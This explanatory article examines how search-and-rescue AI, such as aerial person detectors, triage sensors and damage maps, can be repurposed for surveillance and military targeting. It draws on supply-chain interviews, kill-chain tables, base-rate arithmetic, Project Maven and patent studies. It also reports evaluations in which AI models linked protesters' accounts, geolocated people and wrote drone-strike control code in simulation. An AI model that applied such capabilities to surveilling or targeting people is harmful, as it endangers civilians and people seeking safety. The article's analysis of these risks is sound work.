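# Humanitarian AI capabilities reused for targeting and surveillance

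## Dual use, pipelines and who can see what

Humanitarian workers use artificial intelligence (AI) software to find lost people from the air, map flood damage and rank casualties by how urgently they need care. Armed forces, police and border agencies want many of the same functions. They can often use a rescue team's software, sometimes with little change, and its developers may never hear of the new use.

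On 29 June 2021, a team from the Bieszczady Mountain Rescue Service in south-eastern Poland was searching for a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had recently had a stroke and had spent a night outdoors. The team took 782 photographs with a drone and ran them through SARUAV, a program that marks people in aerial images. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program marked the man after about four and a half hours of analysis, and that rescuers reached him alive. The batch of 121 photographs that contained him took under six minutes, including the time a human needed to check the hits. Niedzielski, Jurecka and their colleagues work for the program's maker or for mountain rescue services, so they have a stake in the program.

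SARUAV produces a map with yellow pins, a list of coordinates and the image behind each pin, which an analyst confirms or rejects. A border patrol that ran the program over a mountain valley would get the same kind of map, and its agents could drive to the pins to make arrests. A strike unit could treat the pins as candidates for attack. These uses are hypothetical, and the article describes SARUAV only as a rescue tool, but other products are marketed for both rescue and surveillance. The page for *Vision Systems*, a product line from the American defence company Shield AI, lists "Search & Rescue" among its applications alongside reconnaissance and "Border Security & Policing".

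The Polish program would probably not serve a strike unit well as it stands. It needs daylight, open ground and slow flights with the camera pointing straight down, while soldiers hide, jam signals and shoot at drones. A *White paper* (2026) on moving civilian research into defence says that "civil-proven technology is not automatically defence-ready". It also says that drones, sensor networks and robust communications developed for defence are useful in disasters. Reusing a technology usually takes work, and the people who do that work are well placed to know its new purpose.

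### The terms

A capability is something a model or tool can do, whatever its purpose. SARUAV's capability is person detection, which means marking where people appear in an image without identifying them. A pipeline is a chain of components that ends in a decision or action, with each component's output feeding the next. The Polish pipeline ran from a camera through SARUAV and a human checker to a rescue party. Downstream use is what others do with a model, tool, dataset or paper after it leaves its maker.

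Dual use has a narrow and a broad sense. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. People who work in arms control and export control commonly use the narrow sense, which is technology with both civil and military uses. The broad sense covers any technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The choice matters because a tool that police use to track demonstrators could fall outside the narrow sense, since tracking demonstrators is not a military use.

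Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data to purposes it was not introduced for. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension, but the system ends up doing a different kind of task. Koops argues that people who call a change function creep are calling for a debate about it that has not yet taken place.

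### Three routes to a new use

In the simplest form of reuse, a new user runs the same tool unchanged, as when a border agency buys or downloads the program that a rescue team uses. Sometimes the owner changes as well. Sentient Vision Systems, a Melbourne company, made software that detects small objects on land and at sea, and a release from Shield AI (2023) described its systems as working in intelligence, surveillance, and search and rescue. Shield AI agreed to buy the company the next year (Beltran, 2024). By 2025 Shield AI was offering a sensor pod under the ViDAR name, which Sentient had used for its own detection system. According to ASDNews' *Shield AI Unveils ViDAR Pod* (2025), the pod can detect people on foot and supports surveillance, "targeting, and force protection". Sentient had never been purely a rescue firm, so this is more a shift of emphasis than a conversion. A new user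 normally gets the tool through a sale, a licence or a download, and the maker can at least ask at that point who the user is.

A detector's output can be put to a new use without changing the detector. It still produces coordinates, but someone connects the list to a tracking program or a patrol's dispatch desk. Commercial software already works this way. A service that finds a face in a video stream can trigger another company's service that identifies the person, and then a system that raises an alert. The supplier of the face finder may not notice these later steps, because its component still receives images and returns boxes around faces.

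Data can also stay on file and later serve a new purpose. A search flight may leave hundreds of overlapping photographs of tracks, farm buildings and people who were not missing. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a Tilburg University report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) observes that data collected for disaster mapping may become valuable for national security. Some experimental systems also measure a drone operator's heart rate and brain activity to detect fatigue, and Longo expects that employers could later use those measurements for performance rankings, promotion or discipline. Longo presents this as foreseeable but does not document a case. Such reuse may happen years later, after the people who collected the data have moved on.

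### Categories and routines travel too

All three routes involve something one could in principle trace, namely a program, a stream of coordinates or an archive. Longo argues that ways of sorting people and ways of working also move between rescue, policing, border and military settings, and that anyone searching for repurposed devices will miss them.

The main example is "vulnerability assessment". After an earthquake, rescuers use one to decide whom to help first. At a border, officials may use one to sort migrants. In a military reconnaissance mission, the vulnerable are the enemies who are easiest to hit. The estimate (this person is alone, slow, unable to walk) might be identical in all three settings, but the response changes from protection to attack. An organisation only has to adopt the category and attach its own response for this to happen, without copying any code.

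Routines spread less visibly. If a screen always lists certain alerts first, staff come to treat that order as the right one, and the organisation writes its procedures and training around it. Another service that borrows the procedures inherits the same priorities, even if it flies different drones. Labels can spread in the same way. Most readers associate "first responder" with ambulances and fire engines. In November 2026, *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) reported on procurement records in which the US Border Patrol explores drones that would launch within five minutes of an alert and track people suspected of crossing illegally. The records do not show a decision to buy the drones.

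Longo's report is a selective literature review that presents these movements as possible trajectories, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. The report comes from a Dutch project that develops drone swarms for both soldiers and emergency services, which may be why its questions for developers are unusually direct. One is whether the same software is meant to locate both "victims" and "enemy forces", and how the system keeps the two apart.

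### The parties and what each one sees

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about harms their work might enable. In a typical path they sketch, person detection begins as an academic paper, becomes a free pretrained model in an open-source library, and reaches a power plant when a contractor adapts it to the plant's cameras so that guards can spot intruders at the perimeter. A chain like this involves six parties.

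1. The researcher publishes a method and sees how accurate it is on test images. Later users show up, if at all, as citations or download counts. One academic told Widder and Nafus that the possible applications of his method were "potentially endless", and he saw no risk in it beyond those of machine learning in general.

2. The dataset maker chooses and labels the pictures, and so knows exactly what they show. The images used to train SARUAV included small children, stocky men, people in bright clothes and people in camouflage colours. Lost hunters and hikers may well wear camouflage, so there is a good rescue reason to include it, and a military user would benefit just as much. What the dataset maker seldom sees is which models others go on to train.

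3. The model developer knows what the model detects and how often it fails: in ten test flights SARUAV found 67 of 70 people. What the developer sees after release depends on where the model runs. SARUAV runs on a laptop in the field and has no need to send images elsewhere, so its maker can remain unaware of a mission. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers receives the requests, but does not see what the customer does with the answers.

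4. The integrator joins components made by others into a working system. It hears what the customer wants and sees how each output connects to the next step, which gives it the best view of the whole pipeline before anyone switches it on. The view does not last. One of the engineers had built a system on a customer's own site and could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype phase.

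5. The operator runs the system and sees the map, the orders and often the result, but little of how the software was trained or what it filtered out. In products built on language models, every organisation in the chain can add standing instructions of its own, and according to *Position is Power* (2025) each sees only the ones it wrote. A military operator may hold a smaller piece still, because armed forces divide decisions among many people along the kill chain, their name for the steps of an attack.

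6. The person observed sees a drone, or nothing. From the ground it is hard to tell who is flying it, what label the software has attached to the figure below, or how long anyone will keep the pictures. This is also the person who learns most directly what the pipeline was for, when it ends in a rescue, an arrest or a strike.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. SARUAV's maker trained the model, built the finished program and designed its screens with rescuers. When the roles are split between firms, each firm tends to know the companies it deals with but little about anyone beyond them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon".

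Better communication between suppliers and users would reveal only some of the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that ends up using a system may not know of a risk in it. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the combination of components, and appear only once the system is in use. The third reason is a particular problem for rescue software, because a detector, a tracking program and a drone's steering can each pass a careful review by people who don't know that someone will connect them. This division of labour also makes it easy to shift blame after something goes wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes suppliers who blame the way a customer integrated the model and customers who blame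 the model itself, with too few records to settle the dispute.

Still, some of this ignorance is chosen. A technical lead at a firm with defence clients told Widder and Nafus that programme managers serve as a "buffer" between engineers and users, and that he ought to stay out of customer conversations. Another engineer, whose team had been asked by a potential client for "object tracking", looked through the training videos and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would flag them for resting, and the team let the project slide until the client gave up. Twenty-seven interviews, some of them obtained through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how often engineers look away. They do show that people who say they could not have known have sometimes arranged not to find out, and that looking at the data can reveal a purpose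 that the client's name for a project conceals.

### Why "harmful" is in dispute

Even a party that saw the entire pipeline might disagree with others about whether the use was harmful. A state under attack may search drone images for soldiers advancing on its towns. Its government will call this self-defence, a right under international law, and the opposing government will reject the claim. A family living nearby may accept the right of self-defence but still call a strike an abuse because it killed someone who was not fighting. Knowledge of the pipeline might help to establish who died and why the system marked them, but it would not settle which side is the aggressor.

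Border work is also disputed because a single act can be both rescue and enforcement. An agent who finds a dehydrated person in the desert may save that person's life and arrest them within minutes. People who agree on the facts of such an encounter can still disagree about the use of the drone that led to it.

Most companies that sell to armed forces do not think they are turning good tools to bad ends. A release on the website of Sentient Vision Systems gives Shield AI's mission as protecting "service members and civilians", and credits Sentient's own products with saving numerous lives. That can be true, but it does not establish what a particular buyer will do. Longo warns that humanitarian language puts a "moral halo" around a technology, so that a question about surveillance sounds like an objection to saving lives. The word "military" can probably mislead in the opposite direction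 by making a system for finding wounded soldiers sound sinister.

A claim that a use is harmful therefore needs a named source, whether a court, a government, the supplier or the people under the drone. It also needs a stated standard, because a use can be lawful but breach the supplier's terms, or the reverse.

Anyone in one of the six places has to work out what they can know about the downstream use and what they should do with that knowledge. Often one party knows about the use and another has the power to act on it. A researcher may read in a newspaper that an army has adopted a published method, when it is too late to withdraw it. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer in minutes but may know almost nothing about the customer's purpose. The integrator usually has a good deal of both knowledge and power until delivery, and much less afterwards.

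## How a rescue function becomes a step in targeting or surveillance

Rescue organisations already fly drones routinely. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in almost 1,500 drone searches in 2025 (Trong-Johansen and Huse, *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, 2026). Software that searches the images has spread more slowly. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) counted at least 19 proposed detection methods but only three, including SARUAV, that teams had reportedly used in a real search. Most of the newer methods use the same steps to turn images into locations on a map, and those steps determine how much of the work an army or police force could reuse.

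### From photograph to map position

The drone flies back and forth over the search area and takes overlapping photographs, usually with the camera pointing straight down, because vegetation hides less of the ground from that angle. Some teams use a thermal camera, which records heat instead of colour, so a warm body stands out against cold earth. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (Pyrrö, Naseri and Jung, 2021) notes that sun-heated rocks can mask a person in summer.

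In a typical search photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a person measures about 60 by 60, or 0.03% of the area. Neural networks condense an image as they process it, and *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) gives this as one reason they lose small figures. The software therefore cuts each photograph into tiles and examines them separately. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) cuts each large photograph into 20 tiles, which overlap enough that a person on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

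In each tile, the network draws a box around anything that resembles a person and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software merges overlapping boxes and discards those that score below a threshold. Recall is the share of the people present that the software marks, and precision is the share of its marks that are people. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the software keeps more boxes around people but also more around objects such as rocks. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) set the threshold at only 0.01 and then used a second program to discard boxes that looked like ordinary forest floor. This left 34 correct detections and 18 false ones.

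A detection threshold set at one location may fail at another. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set a standard detector's threshold at one mountain location to allow a chosen number of false alarms per photograph. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number.

An analyst then looks at each remaining box. Pyrrö and his co-authors expect rescue software to keep a human supervisor because mistakes can have serious consequences, and they warn that people start to ignore a program that raises too many false alarms. The last step converts a position in the picture into a position on the ground, using the drone's location and height and the camera's direction. Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos (2024) tested three ways of doing this in real conditions in *Person Detection and Geolocation Estimation in UAV Aerial Images*.

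Rescuers need only an approximate position, because a ground team will search around it. Standard tests count a detection as correct if the overlap between the software's box and a hand-drawn one is at least 0.5 of the total area the two cover. Pyrrö and colleagues allow for the ground search by lowering that threshold to 0.0025. A 60-by-60-pixel figure inside a 1,200-by-1,200-pixel box just passes (3,600 / 1,440,000 = 0.0025), and that box covers roughly 20 metres of ground on each side. A patrol could use a position that approximate to stop someone, but a strike on one person would need a finer position from another source.

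### What the software learned from

The most widely used collection of rescue photographs is HERIDAL, which contains 1,647 aerial images of wilderness in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Drones took the images from 40 to 65 metres up, and 3,229 people are labelled in them. A Croatian rescue team helped choose realistic situations. Researchers train their models on 1,546 of the images and test them on the other 101.

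Every HERIDAL image contains at least one person, but almost no images from a real search do, so a detector that scores well on HERIDAL may still raise many false alarms over empty ground. Manzini and Murphy found this in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in Japan in April 2023. Their detector had 84% recall and 79% precision on HERIDAL. They ran it on 18,759 images from the search, and it flagged 1,377. They checked all of these by hand and passed four to the search teams. Wu-Murad was still missing when they wrote their paper. The detector had repeatedly mistaken bushes, rocks and branches for people, and it had missed members of the search party.

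Part of the problem, as Manzini and Murphy point out, is that people in the rescue image collections often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open, while lost people tend to be muddy and to seek shelter. Detectors also perform poorly in the dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who work at an American high school, darkened test images from HERIDAL and from SARD, a collection of drone footage in which actors play lost or injured people. At a level they compare to dim dusk, all three of their detectors found nobody. On 300 real night photographs, the software found 2 of 759 people.

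Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent, because an image with no boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software has failed to detect the people there. An army that used a rescue detector to confirm that a target area held no civilians would face the same problem, with worse consequences.

### Naming the target in words

The detectors described so far search only for people, but a newer type, the open-vocabulary detector, searches for whatever the operator types. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four of these in November 2026 for drones that fly beneath the treetops. Because lost people leave things behind, the team placed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags in forests and filmed them from about the height of a low-flying drone, producing 31,897 images with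 39,831 labelled objects. They combined some of these images with an existing collection of images of people in forests to make a test set of 14,980 images.

Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds into a number from 0 to 100. On this measure, the four detectors scored between 54 and 58 for the word "person" as downloaded, and between 55 and 68 after further training on forest pictures.

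The wording of the query mattered more than an operator might expect. When the researchers replaced "person" with "hiker", one untrained detector's score fell from 57 to 22, while the other three hardly changed. False alarms varied even more. On 4,400 images with no people in them, the same detector falsely marked about 21 people per image at a moderate threshold, while another marked none. Adding the names of belongings to the query helped some detectors. After forest training, one made about 5,200 false person detections when asked only for people and about 300 when asked for belongings as well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the detector could then label a jacket as a jacket instead of a person, though they say their data do not prove it.

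Repurposing a detector of this type may only require typing a different word. Someone could type "soldier" where a rescuer would type "hiker", and the program might well return boxes with scores. Kim and colleagues did not test military words, and they discourage use of their work in autonomous lethal weapons or surveillance. Their results for "hiker" suggest that such boxes would not reliably identify soldiers, but an operator in a hurry might trust them anyway.

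### What a rescue detector adds to an attack

The military kill chain has six steps. The descriptions of "find" and "fix" below follow Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which takes them from intelligence work. Some military users define "find" more broadly, to include the first sighting of something suspicious.

| Step | What it involves | What a rescue detector supplies |
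|---|---|---|
| Find | Picking out a target and learning who or what it is and why it matters | A figure in a picture, with no name and no reason to care about it |
| Fix | Establishing where the target is at a given time | A position, as old as the photograph and often only roughly right |
| Track | Following the target as it moves | Nothing from single photographs, though some newer rescue systems follow people |
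| Target | Deciding whether to attack, by what means and on whose authority | Nothing |
| Engage | Carrying out the attack | Nothing |
| Assess | Judging the result | Nothing by itself, though a second flight could show who is still there |

Rescue research is moving from finding people to following them. Oliver Bimber's group at Johannes Kepler University Linz combines many pictures from a flight so that the leaves blur away and the ground beneath stays sharp. An early version, which Venkat and Anjali describe, found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert, but the drone flew only 35 metres up at about walking pace. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* reports that the group has since used swarms of drones to find and follow moving people, with a success rate of around 90%. In the group's tests, drones look for volunteers hiding in the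 woods, and the method does not depend on whether a person wants to be found.

Surveillance starts with detection, as rescue does. It then involves tracking people, identifying them, recording what they did and acting on that record. A rescue detector does the detection and some of the recording, since it stores pictures with times and places. Some surveillance doesn't require identification. For example, a border patrol could drive to every location marked on SARUAV's map without knowing who was there. Polish Science lists police and border services among the organisations that SARUAV is available to. The listing doesn't show that they use it in any particular way, and these services also search for missing people.

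An attack requires much more. An aerial image in which a person is 60 pixels across does not show the face, so soldiers have to identify the person some other way, perhaps from a phone signal or a lower flight. Knowing the person's name does not establish whether they may attack. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting at the time. They may not attack a fighter whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must assume that he is.

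These distinctions depend on what people are doing and what role they hold, and an aerial photograph shows little of either. Even a visible rifle is not a reliable sign, since a shepherd may carry one and a fighter may not. The single label "person" records neither activity nor role. Software trained on rescue datasets also learns to detect people who are lying still or look hurt, many of whom the law would protect in a war.

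### Why rescuers can use an alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose a team cuts its photographs into 10,000 tiles and 5 of them contain a person. The detector has 90% recall, so on average it marks 4.5 of the 5. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the empty tiles:

- true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- share of alarms that are right: 4.5 / 104.5 ≈ 4%

The detector rarely raises a false alarm on any one tile, but so many tiles are empty that false alarms far outnumber correct ones, which statisticians call a base-rate effect.

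This is a good result for rescuers. At 20 tiles to a photograph, 10,000 tiles is 500 photographs. If an analyst needs a minute to study each one, the batch takes more than eight hours, while checking 104 small crops at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes. A false alarm takes ten seconds to check and, if it fools the analyst too, leads to a wasted walk. Because a missed person may die, rescuers reasonably set their thresholds to miss fewer people, even if that means many false alarms.

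Using the same list to launch attacks would be indefensible, because about 96 of every 100 attacks would hit ground where the software had falsely detected a person. The correct alarms would be no safer to act on. If one of the five people was a fighter and the others were farmers, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would point to the fighter.

A military engineer could fairly object that nobody would use the detector this way, and could raise its threshold. But for nine alarms in ten to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 empty tiles to about one in 20,000. Checking a second photograph helps less than one might hope, because a rock that resembles a person in one photograph will probably resemble one in the next.

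A more realistic search would cover an area where people are common. If 500 of the 10,000 tiles held someone, as they might near a front line, the detector would give 450 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be right. That is a large improvement, but only in detecting people, and the figure would be just as high along a road full of refugees.

Having a person confirm each alarm is a much weaker safeguard in war than in a mountain search. An analyst can dismiss most of the rocks and bushes at a glance, but an image usually doesn't show whether a person is a fighter. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Most came from human error, when forces failed to notice civilians or mistook them for combatants, even though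 these forces carried out legal reviews of every strike.

### Triage and damage maps

Triage software estimates how badly people are hurt. Cameras can detect the slight change in skin colour that comes with each heartbeat, and radar or video can show a chest rising and falling. In 2023 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the armed forces, launched the DARPA Triage Challenge to develop such methods. Competing teams send drones and ground robots into mock disasters to find casualties and report their pulse, breathing, bleeding and responsiveness from a distance. A program can then rank the casualties so that medics know whom to reach first. DARPA intended the results for both battlefields and civilian disasters from the start.

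The base-rate problem applies here too. When only a few of many casualties are close to death, even a good sensor will rank some stable people at the top of the list. A medic who reaches one of them will see the mistake within a minute or so and move on, so most of the harm is a delay in treating someone else. If an attacker used the same readings to decide who could still fight, a wounded man wrongly rated as fit could be attacked again, and no medic would be there to correct the reading.

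Damage mapping compares satellite pictures from before and after a disaster. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a public competition called xView2, with the stated purpose of disaster relief. Its dataset contains hundreds of thousands of buildings, each graded on a four-point scale from undamaged to destroyed. An air force makes a very similar check in the "assess" step of the kill chain, when it finds out which buildings are still standing after a bombing raid.

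Most mapped buildings survive in most disasters, so a damage map will include many false reports of destruction. Relief planners can check a report by telephone or send a truck that turns out not to be needed. A map can also miss a destroyed building, because one whose lower floors have collapsed may look intact from above. Rescuers who find such a building will add it to the map. An attacker who trusted the map might conclude that the first strike had failed and order another when rescuers could already be inside.

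Public records show that the military helped pay for these tools, and their functions clearly overlap with targeting and surveillance. People fear that an army has used an xView2 model to plan a second strike, or a triage sensor to choose whom to shoot, but the evidence here does not show that either has happened. The same is true of fears about a drone from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, which locates disaster victims by their screams. Popular Science's *This drone can detect human screams. What could go wrong?* warns that a military customer could build the function into a kill chain, but it also states that the drone is not a military project and shows no sign of becoming one. By the time Fraunhofer's researchers presented the drone in 2021, they had shown that it worked in an open field. The documented cases of reuse in war and policing mostly involve other kinds of system.

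### How general AI models change the joining

Adding a rescue detector to a larger system requires code to connect the parts. This code converts coordinates, removes duplicates, matches times and passes each result on in a format the next component accepts. The work is mostly routine, but it used to require engineers, who sometimes ask what they are building. General AI models such as Anthropic's Claude can now write much of this code. They can also do some of the analysis that a detector doesn't, including working out who someone is.

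Anthropic published tests of both kinds of ability in September 2026. In the first, models read social media posts from two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. They then sorted people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. A typical case was about 37,000 words long, which would take a human analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, which linked accounts best, finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Other models wrote the posts, which Anthropic concedes sound artificial, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting success against real people.

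Two further tests measured how well models could locate people. Given 6,000 ordinary photographs and no search tools, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 24% of the photographs within one kilometre. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street picture was taken, have a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar but not identical task. In the other test, models tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each user's old posts. The best model had a median error of about 20 kilometres. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within a kilometre. Of those, 95 had more or less revealed their location by mentioning a street, a venue or a university hall, and another 17 had revealed it through dialect, local events or sports teams.

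A location estimate that is off by 20 or 37 kilometres is too imprecise to find someone's address, but an investigator could use it to decide which city to search. Someone has to choose an area before a detector can pick out figures there. The model can supply a likely identity and a district, and the detector can supply the position of a figure it cannot identify. Anthropic did not test the two together, and someone would still have to show that the detected figure was the person behind the account. Anthropic also notes that its tests do not capture the task of locating someone in near real time on a battlefield.

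The weapons tests took place entirely in a simulator. Models wrote flight software for a small drone and revised it using the results of each trial flight. One task was to steer the drone into a vehicle, another to drop a weight on a target, and a third to reach a destination when satellite navigation failed or gave false readings. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model at steering, hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of attempts. Its success rate across all nine versions of the task was 20%, and no model reliably handled camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that dodged. Every model failed the navigation task at its hardest setting.

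These results could understate or overstate the danger. The simulation was much simpler than the real world, and nobody tested the code in flight on real hardware. But the models worked without internet access or human help, both of which a real team would have. Anthropic did not measure how much more a person could do with the models than alone. It also sells most of the models it tested and cites the results when it argues that democracies should protect their lead in computer chips, so it has a stake in how people interpret them. Its account of misuse also draws on real cases, since it has banned developers who were using its models to work on drone swarms.

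Kimi K3, an open-weights Chinese model that anyone can download and run, came close to the best models at linking accounts except in the hardest cases, but it was far behind at steering the drone. Anthropic expects the gap to close. A company can refuse requests to a model on its own servers, but not to a downloaded copy.

In the steering task, Anthropic marked the vehicle in the first frame, so the models had to reach a target that someone else had chosen. The weapons tests show AI helping to "find", "fix", "track" and "engage", but none of them covered whether an attack would be lawful, including the judgement that a rescue detector lacks most, which is whether soldiers may attack a particular person.

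The engineer who recognised garment workers in her client's videos could object because she had to look at the data. If one person can do the work of a team by having a model write the connecting code, fewer people are in a position to notice such a problem, and the model may receive only ordinary requests about coordinates and file formats.

### Detectors that call off an attack

The same technology can protect people. Devitt, Scholz and their co-authors, several of whom work in defence research, describe software that recognises a red cross on tents and trucks in video. In related trials, a detector labelled people who held a white flag, had their hands behind their heads, or had raised their hands away from a gun. The proposal is to place such a detector in a weapon system where it can stop an attack but not start one.

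Devitt and colleagues have real attacks on hospitals in mind. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent, but the forces still took them for military targets. Devitt and colleagues note that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. They believe automatic recognition could have saved medical workers in Yemen.

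That may be too hopeful, because these hospitals were already on no-strike lists. The information existed, but it either did not reach decision-makers in time or did not change their decision. A symbol detector using the same infrared sensor could miss the same marking. The examples are also pictures of successful detections, without error rates for smoke, dust or darkness.

Still, a false-alarm rate that rules out using a rescue detector to trigger strikes can be acceptable in a detector that can only halt them. If 96 of its 100 alarms are wrong, each wrong alarm delays a strike while someone checks, but the four correct ones may each save a hospital. Armed forces would object to the delays, particularly when their own troops were under fire, and an enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. The law already forbids such deception, and Devitt and colleagues suggest that new rules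 may be necessary.

The greater risk for civilians is that crews come to treat the lack of a warning as permission to attack. A crew that believes the software will catch every hospital may look less carefully, and the software gives no warning when it misses one. The same function could also be used to attack the sites it was meant to protect. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russian and Syrian forces attacked medical facilities on purpose, and for an attacker with that aim, a program that finds red crosses from the air would produce a list of targets.

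## What documented cases show

Few of the best-documented cases of reuse involve tools built for rescue. Most concern general image recognition, consumer drones, photo albums, border aircraft and refugee registers. These cases are still relevant to rescue software because the tools, outputs and data were repurposed in the same ways that those of rescue software could be.

### What patents reveal about research

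The broadest measurement covers research, the earliest stage in the chain. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced computer vision papers to later patents, and Nature published a newer version of the study in June 2025. The team linked more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's most influential venue, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers date from 1990 to 2020.

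Six people then read a sample of 100 papers and 100 citing patents line by line and noted what each technology collects data about. By their count, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about humans. Most of these deal with bodies or body parts such as faces (71% of the papers and 65% of the patents). Most of the rest deal with "human spaces" such as homes, offices and streets. Only one paper and one patent deal solely with non-human data. The others refer to "images" or "objects" without specifying whether these include people.

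In the full collection, the team counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of 57 words and phrases. Some, such as "prisoner" and "surveillance", are fairly clear signs, but others are ordinary words, including "face", "hand", "street", "office" and "recommend". The team read ten patents for each word and dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store". It kept "hand", so a patent could be counted because it contained the phrase "on the other hand".

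In the 1990s, 50% of the papers that any patent cited had at least one surveillance patent among those citing them. In the 2010s the share was 79%, and the number of such papers had risen more than fivefold. Much of that rise reflects the growth of patented research in general:

- 1990s: 664 cited papers × 0.50 ≈ 332
- 2010s: 2,327 cited papers × 0.79 ≈ 1,838, about 5.5 times as many
- 2010s, if the share had stayed at 50%: about 1,164, or 3.5 times as many

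Kalluri and her co-authors' definition of surveillance is also broad. It covers gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, which would include SARUAV and the software that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian. The 90% figure is good evidence that most of the field's work involves analyzing people, but it doesn't distinguish searching for a lost hiker from searching for a dissident.

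A more basic objection is that a patent shows only a possible use. Companies patent many things they never build, and patent lawyers tend to list every application they can think of. One patent in the sample names the "automated patrol of large uncontrolled border crossing areas" as an application, but that doesn't prove that a border agency bought anything. The summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says only that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies.

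The study contains a partial reply. It counts statements in the papers and patents themselves, so researchers cannot attribute the results to unforeseen misuse. It also draws on a common argument in surveillance studies that people become fearful and censor themselves when they know someone could be watching. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Luca Soldaini gave the more concrete answer that self-driving cars film pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and police have requested the footage as evidence.

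The point about stated uses seems right, and it counts against the claim that the risk was invisible. But none of these answers includes a count of systems in operation. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* quotes commentary by Jathan Sadowski, who sees "an intimate relationship" between academic research and military, police and corporate surveillance. He may well be right, but showing this would require purchase records and reports from users, which patents don't provide.

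The study's observations about language may be more useful in practice than its percentages. Many papers use "object" to include people. One paper describes improving object classification and never mentions humans in its text, but a tiny label in its first figure reads "person sitting". The engineer who found garment workers in her client's videos had encountered the same usage when the client asked for "object tracking". A reviewer who searches a project description for "people" could miss the project's purpose.

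### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its first job was to get software to detect and classify objects in that video for the campaign against Islamic State. That summer Colonel Drew Cukor, the officer in charge, said the department wanted to detect 38 classes of object.

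The techniques already existed for other purposes. Image classifiers had improved rapidly on everyday photographs of animals, furniture and vehicles, and companies had released the tools for free. Google supplied some of these tools to Maven under a contract it won in September 2017. Most of its employees learned of this in early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public in March. Google replied that it was providing open-source software to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

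Google's component was meant to support the "find" step of the kill chain, and the people reviewing its output worked for an armed force at war, though Google's description of the component itself may have been accurate. This is the clearest case of a maker that knew its customer and the general purpose from the start. Google's engineers knew less, and after they found out, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. The protest led Google to announce in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

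Project Maven continued because other suppliers took over Google's work. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked the software's suggestions. Her account is firmer evidence than a patent because a named official described the use, but it came from the side that carried out the strikes.

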